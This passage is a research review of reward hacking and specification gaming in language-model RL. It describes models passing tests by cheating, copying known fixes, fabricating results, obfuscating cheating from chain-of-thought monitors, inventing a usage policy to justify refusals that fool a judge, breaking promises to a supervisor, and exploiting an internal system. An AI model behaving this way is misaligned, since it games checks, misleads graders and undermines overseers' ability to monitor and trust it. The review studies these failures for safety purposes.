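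The most reliable method combined the preference data from all rounds and restarted the language model from its pre-RL version each time. Four rounds take about four times as much RL compute as one, but the final model differs from the pre-RL version only by the last round of training. Continuing from the previous round's model worked less well, because models that had already overoptimised were hard to repair.

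Newer models also benefit from fresh feedback. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, and a copy of the model in training as the proxy grader. With a fixed grader, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied between runs with the same data, so a developer could not safely reuse a stopping point from an earlier run.

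Ye and Benton compared each method with training directly on the expert's scores. With a fixed grader, Qwen achieved 8% of the possible improvement and Haiku 39%. When the researchers retrained the grader every few hundred steps on the expert's written feedback, the models achieved between about 80% and 100%. These runs could therefore use more RL steps and still produce better models. Graders that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, however, failed within 200 steps of every update.

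### Later tests of the curve

Overoptimisation also occurs without RL. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model and no rollouts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts. As KL distance increased, summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain.

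With a weak limit on KL distance, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so overoptimisation appeared with very little compute. Larger models were less prone to it, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' finding on model size. One likely reason is that in DPO the language model is also the reward model, so making it larger improves both.

The same curve appears when a language model grades answers against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a harder set. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, and the gap between the two scores had widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

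Aouad and colleagues extended the law to include the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL distance exceeds that logarithm, increasing the distance further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

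Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises its logarithm from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data only roughly doubles the KL distance a developer can safely use. The theoretical gain in true reward is about 40%. The measured peaks fitted the square-root law closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so they have not shown that the law holds for RL training.

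Guarding too heavily against errors in the reward model can make results worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a standard method that optimises for the worst case among plausible rewards. The method's best gold score was lower than that of ordinary PPO.

### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model is only a stand-in for true quality. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and an answer about potholes, which the proxy selected at n = 30,000, at 0.55. The experiment therefore counted the wrong answer as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

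The second gap can be large even when the labels come from people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers. The reward model had learned from ordinary users' preferences. Human evaluators had three minutes per question. Their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points after RL, but accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%, because the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. With these evaluators as the gold standard, the training would have looked like a success.

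Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn to fool the gold-standard judge too. Their judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on its scores to serve as graders. The gold score rose and then fell when the graders gave a score immediately, as in the 2022 experiment, but it climbed to a high level when the graders reasoned first.

The answers behind those high scores were often useless. The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused the request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and called its refusal appropriate. The gold judge gave these answers high scores even though the researchers had added an instruction to prevent such tricks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had thought their models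 too weak to manipulate a judge and had warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

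## Reward hacking observed during training

A test or a rule gives an exact score but checks only part of what the developer wants. A gap in the tests, like the one in the median example, does no harm until the model exploits it. If the exploit earns full marks, RL makes similar answers more likely. Performance can therefore improve steadily and then collapse within a few dozen steps.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and left a loophole in the prompts. The training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. When they tested the model without the loophole, its score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training problems and reached zero after two.

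### How a loophole spreads

RL can strengthen an exploit only after the model has produced it. Suppose a model tries a working exploit in one rollout in a million. A run of 100 steps with 512 rollouts per step, the batch size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, has about a 5% chance of producing the exploit. Over R1-Zero's full 10,400 steps, the chance is more than 99%. A longer run is therefore more likely to produce rare exploits, if the environment contains them.

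Under GRPO, training reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the model cannot yet solve honestly, because a rollout's advantage depends on how the other attempts at the same problem score. An exploit that is the only one of 16 rollouts to pass has an advantage of +3.87, which drops to +0.88 if eight honest rollouts also pass.

The training score does not reveal a shift from correct answers to hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that expected reward depends on how many answers the checker accepts, regardless of how many of them are hacks.

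A model may also fail at an exploit before it succeeds. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems in an environment where they could rewrite the tests. For about ten steps, their attempts to cheat failed. They then went back to solving the problems until about step 25, when they found a version of the exploit that worked. After that, they mostly cheated. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. A developer who stopped at step 20 would have seen a model that appeared to have given up cheating.

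### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking happens during training, while specification gaming is the same kind of behaviour on a task after training, such as a benchmark or a customer's request. During a run, researchers often save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and test them on benchmarks. Cheating on those benchmarks is specification gaming, but also good evidence of what the training has been rewarding.

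A model that reasons about how its work will be graded isn't necessarily reward hacking. It may write in its chain of thought that hidden tests probably include negative numbers, and then handle them correctly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model could also learn a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to pursue what a grader rewards.

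### Exploits in OpenAI's coding run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from a leading developer's own training. OpenAI was training its most capable reasoning model at the time to add features to software, and rewarded it for passing all the unit tests. The model found two general ways to avoid the tests, either ending the program before all of them had run or making the testing software skip them. Each exploit spread to nearly every training environment, and its rate dropped quickly once staff fixed the bug that allowed it.

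The researchers monitored the run with an older model, GPT-4o, which read each rollout and looked for cheating. It caught 95% of the rollouts that used either exploit when it could read the trained model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions. It also flagged smaller bursts of cheating that relied on weaknesses in particular problems, such as leftover reference solutions or tests with poor coverage.

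In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less capable model in the same kind of environment and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. The share of solutions that cheated rose steadily throughout training. An easily found loophole can therefore produce a gradual increase in cheating, without the sudden jump that follows a rare discovery.

They then tried to train the model not to cheat by withholding the reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. Early in training, the model solved more problems honestly and cheated no more than before. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that the monitor missed began to rise quickly. By the end, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer showed this and the monitor caught almost none of it. Withholding the reward had made the monitor part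 of the proxy reward, which further training then overoptimised.

This is some of the clearest evidence that the amount of training matters, because the outcome got worse while the monitor and the tasks stayed the same. Baker and colleagues also say that OpenAI's models found more complex exploits as the company scaled up RL, though they call this anecdotal.

### Qwen with and without safeguards

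The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The team trained a software-engineering version of it to fix real bugs taken from GitHub, which also hosts the fixes. The team had removed the obvious traces of those fixes from each environment, but in the later stages of RL the model learned to retrieve the fixes over the internet. The team compared training with and without a block on this shortcut.

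The model needed the internet for legitimate work such as installing software, so the team couldn't disconnect it. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a tool for downloading from it, and told the model that the action was prohibited. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking.

The report charts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, over the course of RL with and without the block. With the block, the model learned to work on a problem for longer, and its average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. Without it, the model learned to look up the reference solutions as it became more capable, so its score mixed real repairs with copied ones.

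A later paper by the same team, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), gives numbers for a similar comparison. The team trained another model, Qwen-Turbo, with and without a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, network use and edits for signs of a shortcut. When the monitor found one, the algorithm reduced the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model examined new rollouts for shortcuts that the monitor did not yet cover, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's checks.

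The paper counts a solution as clean if it passes the tests without triggering the monitor. Adding the clean and flagged solutions gives the total pass rate:

| Benchmark | Passed, no monitor in training | Clean, no monitor in training | Passed, monitor in training | Clean, monitor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
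| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor had a pass rate almost eight percentage points higher but produced a third fewer clean solutions, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred it. Its clean solutions also fell sharply late in training while its pass rate stayed high, which did not happen in the monitored run.

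The clean rate is an imperfect measure of the model's ability because it counts a flagged solution as a failure even if the model could have solved the problem honestly. It also relies on the same monitor that was used to penalise the model during training, so the model may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor misses. Regular updates to the monitor reduce that risk, as does examining actions, which are harder to disguise than a chain of thought. Even so, the fall in flagged successes from 28.6% to 0.6% is probably somewhat larger than the real fall in cheating.

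The paper also shows how fixing an environment changes which behaviours RL is likely to strengthen. On training tasks from which the team had already removed obvious leaks, 60.0% of all rollouts passed. The pass rate was 41.5% among rollouts that tampered with the software that ran the tests, and 72.3% among the 4.3% of rollouts that retrieved an existing solution. These are correlations, and a model may tamper more often on hard problems, but they suggest that after the fixes, tampering no longer raised reward while retrieval still could.

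### Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and reports that the model found increasingly sophisticated workarounds as it became more capable. One way to create such a task is to delete a feature from working software and ask the model to rebuild it, rewarding it for passing the existing tests. This method tends to leave traces of the answer. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it worked out how a software library behaved by decoding the compiled version.

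Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools but does not say how common they were. It also increased training compute and replaced tasks with harder ones as the model learned to solve most of the originals. Readers of its account therefore can't separate the effect of having more tasks from those of more compute, harder problems or a better model.

Adding tasks does not by itself expose a larger share of rollouts to loopholes, because a set 25 times as large can still contain a usable trace of the answer in one task in a hundred. The larger set probably contains more kinds of trace, though, so a general habit of searching for them is rewarded more often. Replacing solved tasks with harder ones also moves training towards problems where honest attempts usually fail, and a successful exploit receives the largest advantage on those problems.

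### Reasoning about grading in o3

RL can change how a model responds to grading even when the model rarely hacks successfully. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined checkpoints from part of o3's RL training, before any safety training. This stage was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tasks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Yet on alignment evaluations, the share of rollouts in which the model wrote that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

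On capability evaluations the share stayed at zero, so the model had not begun to describe every task as an alignment test. A broader category that OpenAI calls metagaming, any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario, increased on both kinds of evaluation. Longer chains of thought do not explain the increase, because on a test that gives the model a reason to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

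Over the same period of training, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed across all training environments remained very low. The extra reasoning also had no consistent effect on behaviour. In a test where the model could misreport its earlier survey answers to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether grading determines what a model does, since a model's talk about grading does not show this. They changed what the model had learned about its grader by writing thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on opposite versions. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences.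 If each copy then writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the grader's preference has more influence than the users' preference.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to each of the other three grew during RL. The balance among those three changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase was less consistent on individual evaluations. It was clear on short programming tasks, but some comparisons on a set of longer tasks showed no increase.

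Højmark and colleagues then used the same method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
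| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the ones that favoured task completion changed little. Most of the difference came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. The gap between the early and late checkpoints also appeared in a second test, which involved falsified reports.

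These results are good evidence that RL increased the grader's influence in this run, especially because the researchers checked several other explanations, including longer reasoning and better recall of the documents. But the results come from one model, and the researchers do not say how much compute separated the checkpoints. Training that rewards hacking directly can have the same effect. When the researchers applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one feature of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

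OpenAI's released o3 also went through safety training. On the falsified-records test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of rollouts at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

### Runs in which models barely learned to hack

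Some models do not learn to hack even when researchers want them to. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and put hints in the prompts that made each exploit possible to work out. It then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trying many versions of RL with different settings and mixtures of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

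In an example run, the gap between the flawed checker's score and a secure checker's score grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. This gap overstates the hacking, because it included programs that were not hacks but had bugs the flawed checker missed.

EleutherAI suspected that the choice of model was responsible. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find exploits when the prompt asked for them, each finding about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used less than 5%.

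The model family can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen hacking take over in even smaller Qwen3 models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two simple loopholes. In one environment, the model could earn the reward by passing tests it wrote itself, and in the other by matching a few visible examples. These loopholes are easier to find by chance than many of EleutherAI's exploits, some of which were difficult even for the best open coding models.

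Earlier training can also determine whether RL leads to hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a number game in which a program could compare the test result with the true answer. When about 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained cheating, larger models reached a hacking rate of nearly 100% within a few hundred steps of RL. Models given the same kind of RL in the same environment, but without this fine-tuning, did not. RL strengthened a behaviour that the fine-tuned models had already learned.

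Developers can also often stop reward hacking by removing the opportunity for it. In the early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models earned rewards by copying solutions from the code's history or from spare copies elsewhere in the environment. The developers deleted those sources and restored protected test files before scoring, so changes to them could no longer affect the result. OpenAI's fixes to its coding environments and Qwen's block on downloads had the same aim, and in both cases the targeted exploit largely disappeared.

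However, a fix blocks only the exploits the developer knows about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which models at OpenAI had exploited an internal software system for more than two months. The company revoked their access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

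### Amount of training and quality of environment

The *SimHack* experiments come closest to separating the amount of training from the way a developer conducts it. Across 325 runs, the researchers recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contained hacking. In some cases, a model that hacked more before RL took longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. One might expect the opposite, because RL mostly strengthens answers that a model already produces, which is why *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) calls the starting tendency to hack a natural factor.

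The training settings also had a large effect on the timing of hacking. Generating more rollouts per problem could bring it on earlier, probably by making rare exploits more likely to appear. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also tended to bring it on earlier, perhaps because honest solutions became too rare late in the run to compete with exploits. By simulating different problem orders in advance, the researchers found four that let training run for an average of 97% more steps before hacking dominated than four standard orders did, with the same problems and loopholes.

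Better rewards reduce hacking with the same amount of training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and made refusal an easy way to earn points. A better one also compared the response with a reference answer. The better reward cut the rate of hacking from 42.6% to 25.5% in a model with 2 billion parameters, as judged by a much larger model, and from 18.3% to 11.9% in a model with 32 billion.

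Adding a check that is easy to satisfy can increase reward hacking, so the number of checks in an environment is a poor guide to its quality. When the researchers also rewarded responses for mentioning visual evidence, using a keyword search to check, hacking in the smaller model rose slightly, to 27.7%.

An environment's quality also depends on the model being trained. The protections in Qwen's coding environments were adequate early in RL, but the model later became capable enough to get around them. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. A developer that trains for longer therefore has to keep repairing its environments, and the risk of reward hacking grows if spending on RL rises faster than the work on repairs.

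Compute is a weak guide to hacking unless the environments are known. The 325 *SimHack* runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 each on average, and hacking came to dominate in many of them. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-GPU-hour run on mathematics problems was still improving slightly at the end.

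## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

A model's cheating on its training tasks does not show how the finished model will behave on a customer's task or an outside benchmark. Comparing released models from different companies doesn't show what RL changed, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and safety training. Companies also keep their training recipes secret, which, according to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), makes it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimisation in frontier models.

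The best public test compares two models that share a pretrained base, one of which has had much more RL. Both started with the same knowledge, so any difference in specification gaming must come from what the developer did after pretraining. The cause may not be RL, though, because developers often change the fine-tuning data and safety training at the same time. The model with more RL is also usually more capable, so it may be able to cheat in ways the other can't.

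### Four pairs of open models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the answers. The model games this task if it invents a summary without mentioning the empty file. Two settings use programming problems in which one unit test expects a wrong answer, so an honest solution cannot pass every test.

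The researchers ran four pairs of open-weight models through these settings:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1;
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2;
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B;
- two versions of Olmo 3 Think 32B, from before and after its preference tuning and RL.

In every pair, the model with more RL gamed 32% to 170% more often. R1 did so 56% more often than V3. Olmo's increase was the smallest, probably because its earlier version had already learned from reasoning text generated by QwQ-32B and R1, which other developers had trained with RL.

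Averaged over the models, gaming increased in seven of the eight settings. The average relative increase was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. An increase of 301% roughly quadruples the rate, which could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. If the starting rate is low, even a large relative increase can be a change of only a few percentage points.

The difference between coding and other tasks fits what the developers trained on, since all four RL recipes included mathematics and programming. But it may also reflect the models' ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, including the one with the empty file, and cheating requires being able to finish the task. RL may therefore have made these models more willing to cheat, more able to, or both.

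The researchers also tested frontier models whose pre-RL versions are not public. Grok 4 had the highest rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. This ranking does not establish that RL spending explains the difference. xAI advertised RL "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4, but Anthropic has not published what share of either Claude model's training compute went to RL, and safety training could explain the ranking just as well.

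### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The gap is much larger in longer tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a command line and a folder of files and asked them to build data pipelines, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct datasets. Every task has an honest solution, but the folders also contain shortcuts like those that ordinary test software tends to leave open. Thaman counts a run as an exploit if its log shows the model taking a shortcut, even if the final answer is correct.

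In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the program that would grade its submission and found that the program checked only for the right files and numbers. It then made up plausible results and submitted an empty model file.

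DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, the highest rate of the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited one. R1-Zero's RL used only about 0.2% as many FLOP as its pretraining, so a small RL share does not guarantee that a model will avoid exploiting shortcuts.

The sample is small. Each model attempted 40 task instances, ten from each family, plus 35 chains of linked tasks. Thaman scores the six steps of an instance separately, which would give about 275 observations per model, with about two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, are far apart, so the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

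The breakdown by task family is less reliable. Thaman reports a rate between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in every family, but a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. Measuring rates that low would take well over a hundred observations per family, more than the described design provides. Thaman's argument that the gap appears consistently in all four families therefore adds little to the overall comparison.

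Thaman acknowledges that the two models also differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. V3's post-training focused on supervised fine-tuning, which R1-Zero did not receive, so part of the gap may exist because R1-Zero was never trained on examples of how an assistant should behave.

DeepSeek's R1 offers a hint of how much the missing fine-tuning matters, because DeepSeek gave it both supervised fine-tuning and RL. In the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, R1 gamed the tasks about one and a half times as often as V3. In Thaman's benchmark, R1-Zero did so 23 times as often. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but testing V3, R1 and R1-Zero on the same benchmark would help separate the effect of RL from that of missing fine-tuning.

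Thaman finds the same direction of change at other companies, with exploit rates rising from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, and from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison for Anthropic is weaker. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as the model closer to RL and the later Sonnet 4.5 (0%) as the one with broader safety training, but Sonnet 4.5 may well have had more RL, in which case the exploit rate fell as RL increased.

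Small experiments can separate the effects of the training stages more cleanly. *Countdown-Code* found that a few cheating examples in fine-tuning primed models to cheat during RL. Without those examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers also tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems not used in the training. Of the Qwen3-8B solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were cheats after fine-tuning and 17% after RL. RL thus increased cheating on new tasks, but the models had been trained in an environment with a deliberate loophole and had already seen examples of how to cheat.

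### Harder tasks and closed loopholes

Gaming rates also depend heavily on the task. Thaman made a harder variant of each step by adding data, distractions and tighter time limits while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and no model's exploit rate fell:

| Model | Standard variant | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
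| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be individually significant, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly found that most of the five newer models it tested on text games hacked more as the games became harder. A hacking rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about the rate on hard ones.

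The apparent effect of RL post-training also depends on difficulty, so no single multiplier describes it. R1-Zero's rate is 23 times V3's on the standard variants but less than six times V3's on the harder ones, even though the gap in percentage points is wider there.

Closing the loopholes had a larger effect than making the tasks harder. Thaman moved the grader out of the model's reach, removed files that gave away answers, varied file names and added checks at each step. The exploit rate, averaged over models and tasks, fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure, protecting the grader and checking submissions strictly, cut exploits by 41.5%, so most of the benefit came from combining measures.

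Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a similar exercise at Cursor. The fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual are public, so Cursor deleted each project's code history and blocked internet access except for installing software. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score then fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

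An auditing model classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions as having retrieved the known fix. Those solutions account for about 55 of its 87 points, but closing the loopholes lowered its score by only 14 points. Apparently, the model could have solved most of those problems without looking up the fix, but looked it up anyway. A fall in score therefore understates how often a model cheats, although it shows how much cheating inflated the result better than the rate of cheating does.

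Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell more than that of any other model Jain tested. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and attributes most of the model's total compute to its own continued pretraining and RL. Running the same test on Kimi K2.5 would show whether Cursor's training caused the larger fall, but Jain's published results do not include that model.

Instructions can also reduce some cheating. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not solve, gaming in the empty-file setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The same kind of instruction worked less well on the programming problems with a faulty test. Jain notes, however, that cheating attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

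### Whether more capable models game more

RL usually makes models more capable, so it could lead to gaming indirectly if capability itself leads to gaming. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because benchmarks count different things.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking in more capable models. They asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. Nearly all models passed almost all of the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did worse on the hidden ones.

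That gap also includes ordinary failures. In one database, each command worked alone but the commands could not share information, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate cheating, and they found deliberate exploits were rare. A weaker programmer would produce the same gap without trying to game the tests. SpecBench therefore supports the claim that capable models build better software more strongly than the claim that they cheat less.

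It also contains one very clear exploit. When asked to write a compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent made a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program controlling the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. No model parameters changed, so selecting results by an imperfect score can produce this outcome even without further RL.

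More complete tests did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of how features work together, the gap on a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Thaman's measures blocked ways of getting an unearned score, whereas these tests required harder work, which some agents could not do.

Evaluations of newer frontier models found a great deal of deliberate cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests such models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. METR did not publish the rate, but cheating greatly affected its estimate of the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimate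 was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data on several long tasks.

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a high rate, trying to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, according to another METR report that Rogero quotes. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The 80% figure includes any hacking attempts that failed.

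Yet Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of relying on loopholes in Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model and reasoning setting | Ordinary access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
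| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

The fall grows with each new version of Opus but not from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 looks nearly honest on this benchmark but tried to cheat in most of its attempts at MirrorCode, which shows that a single benchmark can be misleading. The two benchmarks use different measures, and MirrorCode is harder because rebuilding a program is a far larger job than fixing one bug.

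The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises with strict limits on what they were allowed to attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to break the rules, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI suggests that the details of each model's training, including its alignment training, matter more than capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the GPT models could be due to chance, so GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out here as it did in METR's evaluation.

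None of these evaluations separates the effect of RL from the effect of capability. A newer model has usually had more RL, but also better pretraining, different environments and different safety training. These studies can show whether gaming is rising among released models, but not how much of any rise is due to RL compute.

### The missing dose–response experiment

A before-and-after comparison can show that RL raised gaming in a particular model, but not how gaming changes with the amount of RL. Medical researchers make the same distinction between comparing a drug with no treatment and measuring a dose–response curve, which shows the drug's effect at several doses.

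The gaming rates of V3 (0.6%) and R1-Zero (13.9%) are not enough to predict R1-Zero's rate after ten times as much RL. If the rate jumped early in training and then levelled off, it would stay near 14%. If each tenfold increase in compute added four points, it would reach about 18%. If the model kept discovering new exploits that worked on many tasks, it might reach 50%. All three curves can pass through both measured rates.

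A direct test would train copies of one frontier base model with different amounts of RL, perhaps 1, 10 and 100 units. The tasks, checks and later safety training would have to stay the same. Researchers would then measure how much each copy games new tasks. No such public study appears to exist.

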